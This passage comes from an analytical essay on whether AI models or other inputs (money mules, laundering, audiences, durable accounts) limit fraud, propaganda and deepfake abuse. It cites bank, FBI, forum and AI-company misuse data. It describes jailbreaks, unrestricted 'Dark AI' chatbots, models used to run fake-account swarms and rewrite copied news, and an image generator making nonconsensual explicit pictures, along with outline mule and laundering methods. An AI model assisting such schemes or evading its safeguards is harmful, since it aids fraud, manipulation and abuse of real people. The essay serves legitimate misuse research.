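Other suppliers eventually appeared. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes specialists who took card payments for sellers of counterfeit electronics and luxury goods. They filtered out suspected test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. In 2011, a new bank account had taken days or weeks to arrange, but within about five years specialists were running a dedicated service for sellers whom brand owners were pursuing. The supply of card processing was probably much more elastic over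 years than over weeks.

### When the victim makes the transfer

Florêncio and Herley's mechanism works only if the account holder has not agreed to the payment. Banks call this unauthorised fraud. In authorised fraud, swindlers persuade the account holder to send the money herself, as on the fake trading site. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects figures from British banks, authorised losses rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while unauthorised losses fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million. Authorised losses were slightly higher in 2021 than in 2025.

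Most of the unauthorised total is card fraud. Theft through online, mobile and telephone banking, the category closest to what Florêncio and Herley studied, came to £104.4 million in 2025, 27% less than the year before. Investment scams alone cost more than twice as much, a record £221.5 million. Some of those scams probably began in earlier years, since UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud.

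A victim who cooperates can do what the mule used to do by passing the bank's checks, ignoring its warnings and approving a payment that is hard to reverse. But *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the British security think tank RUSI, found that mules still play a significant part in authorised fraud. Their main job now is to quickly hide where the money went.

Lloyds Bank funded the study and supplied its records, which cover £7.2 million that left known mule accounts over eight weeks in 2024. Nearly 28% of the money that came into these accounts left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within the hour. Instant bank transfers carried 57% of the outgoing money. Debit card payments made up nearly a fifth, including payments to money transfer companies and spending on food and taxis, and cash withdrawals made up a tenth. About 60% of the accounts were more than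 a year old, so criminals seem to prefer established accounts to ones opened for the purpose. These figures come from a single bank and include only the mules it caught, who may have been less careful than those it missed.

Cryptocurrency can remove the need for a mule's bank account. Westmore and Owen note that in some investment and romance scams, victims buy the cryptocurrency themselves and send it to the scammers, who need to cash out only if they want ordinary money. Savage wrote in the comments on Krebs on Security that pill sellers who could no longer take card payments lost about 90% of their sales, because most American customers wouldn't use an unfamiliar way to pay. He made an exception for frightened people, such as ransomware victims, and for people who badly want what is on offer. A scam victim who trusts his "adviser" and expects to get rich may well belong in that group,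 so closing card accounts would probably hurt a fake trading site less than it hurt the pill sellers.

It is harder to tell whether mules are still scarce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud a National Security Risk to UK, Report Finds* cites the UK's financial regulator as saying that firms closed 226,957 accounts for laundering criminal money in 2024, 23% more than in 2023. UK Finance counted 231,474 cases of authorised fraud that year, roughly one for every closed account. That would fit Krebs's finding that most mules handle a single transfer, but many of the accounts may have served drug dealers or other criminals. The 23% increase could mean that there were more mules or that banks caught more of them.

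Some figures for 2025 look more like a sign that mule accounts are scarce. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection company BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62%, while reported mule activity rose by 16%. Authorised losses across the industry rose by 19%. Losses grew about as fast as mule activity and much more slowly than attempts, which is what we would expect if the supply of accounts were the limit. But the same pattern would appear if banks had become better at blocking payments, or if the additional attempts were less convincing. Successful scams also create mule activity, so the two would tend to rise together even if mules were plentiful.

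## Fraud and cybercrime since generative AI

British bank figures for 2025 hint at a shortage of mule accounts, but they don't show what AI has changed. A more direct test is whether people who took up AI made more money. If something other than the model limited them, better models should have added little to their income.

### What forum users did with AI

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain-language requests). They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads, and one of them read over 20,000 more discussions. The team later extended the data to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

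A language model picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads because they seemed to be about vibe coding, and the other 600 came from random samples. The model's picks alone would have made vibe coding look much more common than it was. The random threads included other uses of AI that were far more widespread and that the model had missed completely.

Many beginners were interested in "Dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as free of safeguards, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these chatbots taught anyone a skill or helped a beginner build a working tool. People who said they had developed one of these chatbots admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known trick.

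Skilled users got more out of ordinary chatbots, which saved them time on routine programming. But many of the success stories came from people's day jobs and hobbies, and nobody gave a credible account of using a model to find a new software vulnerability. From January 2026, coding assistants spread quickly on the forums, as they did in legitimate companies. In a common type of thread from this period, someone announced a finished AI-assisted project and later complained that they couldn't make money from it.

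Those complaints are some of the best evidence for the premise, because they show that when one input, software, suddenly became plentiful, people's incomes did not rise. But anyone who did get rich from an AI-built tool would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Search fraud, bots and romance scams

AI was most useful in schemes that already depended on producing a lot of material for a small return. In search fraud, people fill websites with articles, push the sites up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. A model can turn a list of local doctors into hundreds of pages of text. But from 2024, forum users complained that their revenues were falling because people were asking chatbots or reading the AI summaries at the top of Google's results instead of visiting their sites. Many responded by using AI to produce more pages, although they already had plenty of text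 and were short of visitors.

People who run fake social media accounts can use AI to make automated accounts sound more human, but platforms also look at how fast an account acts and which device it uses. Since January 2026, forum users have talked much more about phone farms, which are collections of real phones, and about routing traffic through home internet connections. Hughes and colleagues attribute this partly to platforms' restrictions on devices. The scarce input here seems to be accounts that platforms don't remove, and AI-written posts do not replace them.

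The forums also have a long-standing trade in romance scams and in sexual chats under a false identity. Some sellers used AI to talk to more people at once. Others used generated pictures and cloned voices to be more convincing to a few people, or to get fake accounts past identity checks. But according to forum users, customers had grown suspicious of anything that looked automated, and some had left for companion chatbots. One user guessed that 4,995 out of 5,000 forum members would fail if they tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, because the company behind it had an advertising budget and many fake followers. Another advised a seller who worked with a real woman to stress that she was real and to charge more.

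In these trades, the model often isn't the limit. People complain more about a shortage of visitors, victims and durable accounts than about cashing out, so cashing out isn't obviously the limit either. Hughes and colleagues do list it among the barriers to growth, but they found almost no discussion of AI agents that would do it, and no market for such agents.

Their data come from forums anyone can join. Groups that recruit by invitation may behave differently, and the most professional fraudsters have little reason to post there. Hughes and colleagues say they have little direct insight into the use of deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) against companies, which they think is the work of more professional groups.

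### Did safeguards keep the effect small?

Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards made AI harder to misuse on a large scale, even though users could often get around them. After late 2024, forum members struggled to find working "jailbreaks", which make a model ignore its restrictions, and the ones they found usually stopped working within days or a week. Many switched to models they could run on their own computers. Companies can't patch those models remotely, but they were slower and much less useful.

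This matters because the forum users mostly used restricted models. AI may have made little difference because the other inputs were scarce, or because the users couldn't get the help they wanted. In the fixed-proportions example, safeguards mattered only once they left a crew with less text than its cash-out could handle. The forum posts don't show how close the users were to that point.

For some kinds of misuse, safeguards restrict the main input. In 2023, one forum user was selling fake nude pictures of women for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues take the trade as a sign that safeguards were having some effect, because buyers would be unlikely to pay for something they could easily make themselves. They suggest tracking such prices over time. A more effective safeguard would presumably raise the price.

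It is less clear that safeguards prevented much ordinary fraud. The evidence consists of complaints about jailbreaks, which don't show that people committed fewer crimes. A beginner who can't get malicious code from a chatbot can still download a ready-made script, and a skilled programmer who wants help with a harmless-looking part of a fraud site doesn't need a jailbreak.

### Where fraudsters talk about AI

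If AI helps mainly with the early stages of fraud, we might expect people who work on those stages to talk about it most. Sundriyal and colleagues searched their nine communities on Dread for 32 AI-related terms, from "ChatGPT" to "deepfake", in posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026. They found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 0.3% of the total:

| Stage | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share | Median comments per post |
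|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% | 3 |
| Data acquisition | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% | 3 |
| Technique | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% | 3 |
| Identity | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% | 2 |
| Execution | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% | 2 |
| Extraction | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% | 4 |

The capability stage consists of a single hacking community, which produced 62% of the mentions. The execution and extraction communities produced far fewer, partly because they are small. If they had mentioned AI as often as people who discuss stolen cards and data, extraction would have had about 11 mentions instead of 5, and execution would have had 6 instead of 3. These are too few posts to say with confidence that launderers are less interested in AI than card thieves are. The difference between the hacking community and everyone else is much more reliable.

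Even a reliable difference in mentions wouldn't show who uses AI. Hackers may often discuss ChatGPT without earning anything from it, while launderers may use it to write emails to banks without mentioning it. Launderers may also not need a language model, because moving money between accounts takes little writing. The most skilled launderers may do business in private chats. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI has reached a limit in these stages, is being adopted late, or is already used by people who don't discuss it on forums.

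Launderers may be adopting AI late. AI reached the laundering community after a 27-month delay, so all five mentions there came in the last twelve months of the data. The data end in January 2026, and models have become much more capable since then.

The fact that launderers don't mention AI isn't evidence that laundering is the bottleneck. They might never mention ChatGPT whether they have more customers than they can serve or accounts sitting idle.

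Posts about laundering attracted 5.9 comments on average, compared with 4.5 across all nine communities. Sundriyal and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Every laundering problem may be different, because it depends on the country, the kind of money and how long the owner can wait. A mistake may lead a bank to freeze the money or the police to trace it. Or people in a small community may be more willing to answer one another. The first two reasons would make cash-out a hard stage, though not necessarily the binding input. Sundriyal and colleagues also expect that if AI ever becomes important to the daily work of these communities, it will do so first in extraction, which suggests that they don't regard cash-out as safe from automation.

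They also argue that launderers are a separate group of specialists. They counted 259 people who posted in both the banking and the laundering communities, while their statistical model predicted 892. But the model doesn't seem to account for community size. It also predicts about 892 shared members for banking and hacking, although the hacking community is more than four times as large as the laundering one. If people had joined each community independently and in proportion to its size, banking and laundering would have shared only about 141 members. The real overlap may therefore be larger than chance would produce, so the figures are weak evidence that people who commit fraud can't do their own laundering.

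### What the loss figures show

Victims' reports cover the professional groups that forum data miss. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364, or 2.2% of about a million complaints. These victims lost $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses, with $632 million of it lost to investment scams.

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about it mentioned AI, but an accountant who receives a fluent email from someone posing as her boss can't tell whether a model wrote it. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

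But a complete count wouldn't measure uplift either, because fraudsters might use AI in every scam and still steal the same amount as before, only with less work. Average losses don't show whether AI helps them steal more, because the difference varies by type of scam. People who mentioned AI lost more than others in investment scams (about $145,000 on average, compared with about $117,000) but less in romance scams (about $30,000, compared with about $40,000).

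Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about $3 billion a year. After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, they rose by about $3.5 billion a year, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. If AI had removed the main limit on fraud, we might expect a sharper change. But the pandemic may have inflated the earlier increase, and the price of cryptocurrency and people's willingness to report fraud also affect the totals.

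Reported losses are also a small part of total losses. Americans reported a record $15.9 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2025, 25% more than the year before, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026). The FTC estimates that real losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion, roughly sixteen times what people reported to it that year. UNDP's *Countering Digital Scams* (2026) estimates worldwide losses at $442 billion to $1 trillion a year. With estimates this imprecise, a large effect of AI could easily go undetected.

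The FBI received 48% more complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025 than in 2024, but losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. The cause may be saturation, with more swindlers pursuing victims who have less to lose, which would fit the falling returns that forum users describe. But the average would also fall if more people with small losses had started to complain.

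### What scam centres pay for

Much of this money goes to scam centres, workplaces whose staff defraud people in other countries. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, examines these centres in four regions. It draws on ten case studies carried out in 2025 and on interviews with scammers, former convicts, police officers and prosecutors. The study found centres in prisons, flats and office blocks, and in walled compounds in South East Asia, where about 300,000 trafficked people work.

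Amerhauser and Goodwin think these centres are easy to start. A beginner needs a worker with an internet connection and can buy scripts, contact lists and software from specialists. Rival groups seldom fight over victims, and the study suggests the market may be "in some ways unlimited". They do, however, clash over payment channels and money laundering.

This exception is good evidence for the premise. Criminals would have little reason to fight over something they could all buy cheaply, so the conflict suggests that ways of receiving and moving money are scarcer than victims or scripts. But this is a brief observation from interviews, and the conflict may have another cause. Launderers have many chances to steal the money they hold for customers, and the fights may be about those thefts.

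The study also reports what some of the inputs cost:

| Input | Where | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 phone numbers | Germany | €5 |
| Detailed records on 100,000 people | Germany | €500,000 |
| Access to a person's bank account | Thailand | about $15–50 |
| Rent of a person's bank account | Türkiye | about $180 |
| Mules' accounts for prison scams | Colombia | about 10% of the profits |
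| Scam workers | Nigeria | up to 40% of the takings |
| Police protection for a scam centre | Ukraine | $10,000–15,000 a month |
| Senior prison guards' share | Colombia | about 50% of the profits |

Contact data is clearly not scarce. For €5, a crew can buy either 100,000 German phone numbers or the detailed record of one person. The evidence on whether money mules are scarce is mixed. A bank account costs only $50, which suggests they are not, but gangs have reportedly trafficked people from Thailand to Cambodia for the use of their accounts and held others captive in "mule stables" in Thailand. Either usable accounts are much harder to get than the price suggests, or gangs want to control the owners to stop them from keeping the money or calling the bank.

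The Colombian figures suggest that guards' permission is another input to prison scams. Mules receive about 10% of the profits, while higher-ranking guards take about half. The guards control a cheap workforce that can't leave, and nobody in the prison can run a scam for long without their permission. If the supplier of the scarcest input gets most of the surplus, as in the earlier model of crews that bid for cash-out, then permission may limit these scams more than the supply of accounts does. But the guards might also take half simply because they can threaten the prisoners.

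Protection also matters outside prisons. Amerhauser and Goodwin found that scam centres do best when they are protected by senior officials or politicians rather than by a few bribed police officers. In some countries, officials in effect license the trade by letting well-connected groups operate and closing down the rest. A model can't provide this protection, and a small group may be unable to buy it at any price.

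### How criminals launder the money now

Laundering methods vary with how the victim paid. In the Colombian prison scams, money rarely stays in a mule's account for more than five minutes before it moves to a "collector" account, which gathers payments from several mules. Nigerian groups in South Africa pay local people to open accounts and then keep the phones with the banking apps on them. They also buy and resell luxury cars so that the bank cannot recover the money.

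Some groups avoid banks by sending a courier to the victim's door. In 2025, the FBI received only about 725 complaints about couriers who collected gold or cash, but the losses came to $312 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. That is more than ten times the average loss in complaints that mentioned AI. A crew with a way to collect the money can take a lot from each victim, although couriers presumably visit only victims who have a lot to hand over.

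To launder larger sums, criminals increasingly use Chinese-language networks that advertise on Telegram. Scammers find these networks through "guarantee" platforms, online marketplaces that hold the money until both sides have kept their promises. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, scammers can also buy victims' data, SIM cards and fake investment websites on these platforms.

Estimates of how much the networks launder differ widely. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026) reports that Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, put the figure at $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of all the cryptocurrency laundering it detected. A competitor, TRM Labs, put it at over $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*. That is more than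 Chainalysis's figure of $82 billion for cryptocurrency laundering of every kind. Both companies sell services to banks and governments worried about such crime, and both totals include money from drugs and other offences, so the totals are poor measures of how much fraud money needs laundering.

The companies agree that the networks are large, and by Chainalysis's count they grew quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that the networks went from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets a few years ago to nearly 1,800 in 2025. *Chinese-Language Networks Now Drive 20% of Crypto Money Laundering* (Kim, 2026) reports that one type of laundering service took 236 days to reach $1 billion. CoinGeek's *Chinese-language networks dominate $82B illicit fund laundering* repeats Chainalysis's figure that money flowing into these networks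 grew 7,325 times faster than money flowing into centralised exchanges, which mostly reflects how close to zero the networks started.

Laundering may still be a bottleneck despite its rapid growth. Demand may have grown even faster, and some of the business moved from other channels. Chainalysis notes that criminals have been using centralised exchanges less, possibly because exchanges can freeze their funds. But the growth suggests that laundering capacity can expand over a few years as demand rises. If so, AI could add many thefts even while laundering remains the limiting input.

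Laundering fees would help settle the question, because a shortage should drive them up, but there is little good evidence on them. The reported volumes don't include a price, and the rents for bank accounts are the price of only one part of the work. Amerhauser and Goodwin mention that South East Asian "gateway" companies charge a fee to connect scam centres with launderers, and that laundering services compete with each other to some extent. If that competition is strong, scam centres may have little trouble finding a launderer. Data on the same networks' fees over several years would be far more useful than another estimate of their turnover.

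### How far the premise holds for fraud

Inputs other than the model seem to limit the small-time fraudsters who use open forums. They have been able to generate text easily since 2022 and code since early 2026, but many still can't make money from either. They often lack an audience rather than a way to cash out, though this varies by type of scheme. The main doubt is whether unrestricted models would have helped them more.

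The evidence on what limits scam centres is mixed. The cost of protection and conflict over payment channels suggest that something other than the model limits them. But these groups already have much of what forum users lack, such as advertising, launderers and political connections. A better model may help them more than it would help a beginner, and forum data would not show this difference.

The size of their workforce is another reason for doubt. Criminals have trafficked 300,000 people into compounds, where many spend their days chatting to victims. Forced workers may just be cheaper than willing ones, but labour may also limit how many victims a centre can handle. If so, the premise could be true today and soon stop being true, because language models are good at chatting to strangers.

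## Influence campaigns and abusive content: accounts, audiences and source material

People who spread propaganda don't collect money from victims, so they don't need money mules or launderers. A model can make as much content as they want, but they still have to get people to see it. Reach is the number of different people in the intended audience who see a piece of content. View counts are a poor measure of it because one person may see a post ten times and some viewers may be bots.

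### Plenty of posts, few readers

An influence operation is an attempt by people who hide their identity to sway public opinion or politics. Such operations had more posts than readers well before generative AI. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes a 2017 Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes but was producing none within a couple of hours. Spamouflage, a network that supports the Chinese government, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but all the reactions to its posts came from its own accounts.

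A new account has no followers, and an established account's followers have limited time to read. If an established account posts fifty times a day instead of five, its posts mostly compete with each other for the same people's attention. Platforms can show a post to strangers, but they tend to choose posts that other people have already responded to.

Nimmo argues that researchers who catch an operation while it is running can't measure whether it has changed anyone's mind. They can see how far its content has spread, and content has to reach a community before it can influence it. Nimmo's scale has six categories:

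1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading.
3. It spreads on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

### What the AI companies found

OpenAI grades influence operations on this scale. It described seven in three reports between February and August 2026: four in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the same scale. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December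 2025 and August 2026.

The operators mostly used the models as writers and translators. They generated comments in batches, translated Russian articles into Argentinian Spanish, wrote long opinion pieces for African news sites and polished reports to their managers. Some asked for text without dashes so that it would look less like AI writing. A Turkish company used Claude to build software that ran about a thousand fake accounts and targeted Malaysian voters in all 222 constituencies.

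Most of these operations had small audiences:

| Operation | Audience on social media | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", from China | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | No sign that it reached real communities | 2 |
| Fake news videos in Bangladesh | No sign of an audience beyond the channels that carried them | 3 |
| Fake research institute, from Russia | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
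| "Fish Food", from Russia | Main Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3 |
| "Trolling Stone", aimed at Argentina | Pages with a few hundred followers; single-digit engagement | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", aimed at Africa | One page with about 3,000 followers; three with almost none | Low 4 |

The two highest-rated operations had some of the smallest followings. They rank above "Fish Food" because news websites published their articles, so the category is a poor guide to how many people saw the content.

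Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that propagandists were using AI for research, writing and translation, but none of their attempts had given them breakthrough capabilities. But these companies see only the operations that use their models or that they find online. A group that hides well and runs its own model may have a much larger audience than any in the table.

### Six tweets from one prompt

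"Fish Food" supplied text to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, and to accounts with no declared connection to it. The operator once generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X (formerly Twitter), each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

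OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI wrote the tweets. Since all six tweets came from one prompt, differences in writing are unlikely to explain such a large gap in views. But follower counts don't fully explain it either, because the larger account had about 725 times as many followers and its tweet got over 2,600 times as many views. The comparison also doesn't show what effect better writing would have had, since a funnier tweet might have got 300,000 views from the same large account. OpenAI had no human-written tweets to compare.

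Better writing would hardly matter for the small account. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of viewers change their minds and that a better model raises this to 2%. An account with 57 viewers would then persuade about 1.1 people on average instead of 0.6, while one with 150,000 viewers would persuade 3,000 instead of 1,500. The number doubles in both cases, but almost all the extra persuasion comes from people who already have an audience.

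Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media outlets such as Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. The outlets already had an audience, and Claude let one staff member produce far more than that person could have written alone. The scarce input for them may well have been editors' time. But extra articles on an existing channel compete for the same readers. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views, although other output went on air.

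### Hundreds of staff and four views

One of the Chinese operations in OpenAI's February report had plenty of labour and accounts. A ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on the operation. These reports suggested that it had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on its own computers.

In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. OpenAI later found what seemed to be the campaign's posts. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days.

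This is good evidence that the model wasn't the limiting input, since withholding it did not stop the campaign, which had staff and other models to write its posts. It also shows that the operators lacked accounts that survived and had real followers, although they could open new accounts by the thousand. But OpenAI probably didn't find everything, and the posts it traced to the campaign may have done worse than posts that blended in.

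Some of the operation's other work didn't need an audience. The user claimed that the operation's staff had provoked a critic on X into arguing with them, then filed thousands of complaints about the critic's replies. X had restricted the critic's account by late November 2025, although OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the cause. A campaign like this could silence someone and still get a low rating for spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits when applied to others.

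### The price of a fake account

Suppliers like the Latvian SIM farm sell verifications, the codes that platforms text to a new user's phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that has tracked the price and stock of these verifications daily. The researchers identified 17 vendors, selected the ten with the most web traffic, and calculate the index from four of those at a time. The paper behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

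Average prices for the year to July 2025 varied far more by country than by type of social network:

| Country | Price per verification | Platform | Price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify, Grindr | $0.08 |

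At these prices, a thousand verifications cost about $100 in Britain and nearly $5,000 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo identification. The real cost can be higher because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one big vendor but over 90% of the time with another. At the worse vendor, a buyer would need almost five attempts per account.

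Vendors also keep millions of verifications in stock for Britain and the United States. Low prices and large stocks suggest that newly verified accounts are not scarce there. But the index doesn't measure the price of accounts with an audience, which operators sometimes seem to buy too. For example, OpenAI found that a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower", which posted content for "No Bell", was originally called "Farmtown5".

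In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations drove up demand on the messaging apps, where users can see which country a phone number comes from. The rise suggests that the supply of local numbers doesn't adjust immediately, but an extra 11 cents or so per Telegram account would hardly stop a campaign.

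Text may not have been expensive either. According to a 2022 study that the Cambridge researchers cite, about €10 bought some 200 fake comments or 90,000 fake views. If a comment cost five cents, including the account that posted it, a model that writes comments for free can save the buyer at most five cents per comment. Fake views are even cheaper, but they don't add readers. The Malaysian platform's operators could set how many artificial views each politician should get, and one request was for a million.

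### Does anyone want more misinformation?

Simon, Altay and Mercier, in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were exaggerated because demand and distribution, rather than supply, limit how much people consume. There was already more misinformation online than anyone could read. Most people see little of it, and the minority who want it can find it without AI. If that is right, using AI to produce more misinformation would do little to increase consumption.

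The company reports mostly support this argument, but three kinds of evidence complicate it. The first is the success of "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" in getting articles onto news sites. Many of the African articles appeared under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. A small newsroom may publish a free, well-written opinion piece and reject a clumsy one, so the quality of the text may itself have brought readers. But the operators may instead have paid for publication. OpenAI doesn't know how these articles got published, and Rybar's list of services for clients included paid publication in French-language media.

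Experiments on AI persuasion usually don't test whether a message can reach an audience, because the researchers recruit people who agree to read it or talk to a chatbot. A large effect shows what a model could do for someone who already has an audience, but not that a person with 827 followers would persuade many people.

The most serious challenge comes from swarms, groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate and respond to real people. A swarm can reach readers before it has followers of its own by replying to other people's posts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that one commercial operation used Claude to run more than 100 accounts, which reached tens of thousands of real ones. Anthropic found that Claude wrote content for these accounts and decided when they would comment, like or re-share.

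That is much better reach than most operations in the table achieved, though contact with an account doesn't mean that its owner read or believed the reply. The Malaysian platform had about ten times as many accounts, and its operators tried to make them look real, but Anthropic found no evidence that it reached authentic communities. If AI swarms become convincing enough that platforms don't remove them, AI will be supplying the durable accounts that the Chinese operation lacked. These two cases don't show how close AI is to doing that.

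### Copied articles and advertising money

Sites that copy other people's work depend on advertising money, as search fraud does. They need articles or videos to copy, a good position in search results or social media feeds, and an account with an advertising company.

Material to copy is widely available online. The fake research institute in OpenAI's August report was a propaganda site, not an advertising business, but it shows how easy copying is. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere, some of them credited to the wrong scholars. One, a paper on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site.

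A model is more useful for disguising the source. The Malaysian platform's operators ran a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse". They collected real news reports, had Claude rewrite them several times, and published them there under invented names. They also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without attribution. Rewriting presumably makes copies harder for publishers and search engines to recognise, in which case the model helps with placement as well as with text.

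Take an invented example in which a site with 1,000 copied articles gets 100,000 visits a month and earns €3 per thousand visits, for a total of €300. Its owner then uses a model to add 9,000 rewritten articles. If each new article attracts as many visitors as the old ones, the site earns €3,000 a month. If the search engine sends no more visitors than before, it still earns €300, and if the advertising company closes the account, it earns nothing. Complaints about search fraud on criminal forums suggest that for many owners the result is closer to €300 than to €3,000.

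In the Bangladeshi operation, making videos took little labour, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. One person used a program to generate at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts, and wrote another program to schedule YouTube uploads a month ahead. The aim was political, but a video farm funded by advertising could work in the same way.

### Sexual images of real people

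The model can be the scarce input for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague this way needs a photograph, a way to turn it into a sexual image, and a way to share the result. The photograph is often already on social media, and a group chat is enough for sharing. Before image generators, the difficult part was making the image, which took editing skill or the money to hire someone who had it.

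Reach also matters much less for fake sexual images than for propaganda. Such an image can do the victim great harm even if only thirty colleagues see it, an audience that would probably be too small for a political post to change anything. Photographs and ways to share the images are both plentiful, so in the fixed-proportions model every extra image the generator makes can become another case of abuse.

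An episode in early 2026 fits this reasoning. Grok, an AI system integrated with X, had an image generator that did not effectively restrict explicit pictures. Users could ask it to alter photographs that other people had posted, and the results appeared on X. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) reports that people used the generator on a large scale to make explicit images out of ordinary ones. As Hughes and colleagues note, some of the images were also violent, and the controversy led to calls to ban X.

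This comes close to showing which input limited the abuse. X already had the photographs and the audience, and abuse grew once users also had an easy way to make the images. But Grok also made sharing easier by posting the results itself, and users who saw other people's images may have copied the idea. These effects are hard to separate from the effect of the generator.

The technical ability to make such images wasn't new, either. The forum seller who charged $1 for a fake nude in 2023 already had it. But there had been few tools that ordinary people could use without paying, searching for them or learning anything. Hughes and colleagues distinguish between harm that a public model allows "out of the box" and harm that takes skilled adaptation. A test of the most an expert can get out of a model would miss this difference, because the expert could have made the images before.

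If the generator is the scarce input, restricting it should reduce the harm. Rescorla thinks companies that run image generators on their own servers could largely stop them from making explicit pictures, since software can already detect nudity. Allowing some explicit pictures and refusing others is much harder, because no general method can tell whether the person in a photograph has consented. Companies also can't control models that people run on their own computers. When Mr. Deepfakes, a website for sexual deepfakes, closed in 2025, some research indicated that the activity moved to other sites and did not decline overall.

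### Can anyone stop the content from spreading?

Rescorla is pessimistic about stopping malicious content once someone has made it. People can send it through the same channels as other content, and tools for detecting AI-generated material make many mistakes. PhotoDNA, which platforms use to find sexual images of children, compares pictures with a database of known ones, so a newly generated image won't match. Disinformation is even harder to stop, because a fake photograph may look ordinary and be objectionable only because someone presents it as real. Rescorla would rather help publishers prove that their content is genuine, for example with cryptographic signatures, although few cameras and websites support these so far.

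Rescorla is mainly asking whether platforms can keep content from circulating at all. They probably can't, but this is consistent with the evidence that propagandists struggle with distribution, because an influence operation needs an audience and its posts can stay online for months without reaching anyone. Rescorla's pessimism does more to weaken the case for controlling distribution when the content is sexual images, because a few private messages are enough to cause the harm and no platform may ever see them.

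Platforms can also judge accounts by their behaviour, as people who run bots have found. This may be why platforms removed so many of the accounts that attacked Takaichi. If a hundred accounts were created on the same day and all post the same link, a platform can spot them without knowing whether a model wrote the posts. Swarms could weaken this defence by making fake accounts behave more like real ones.

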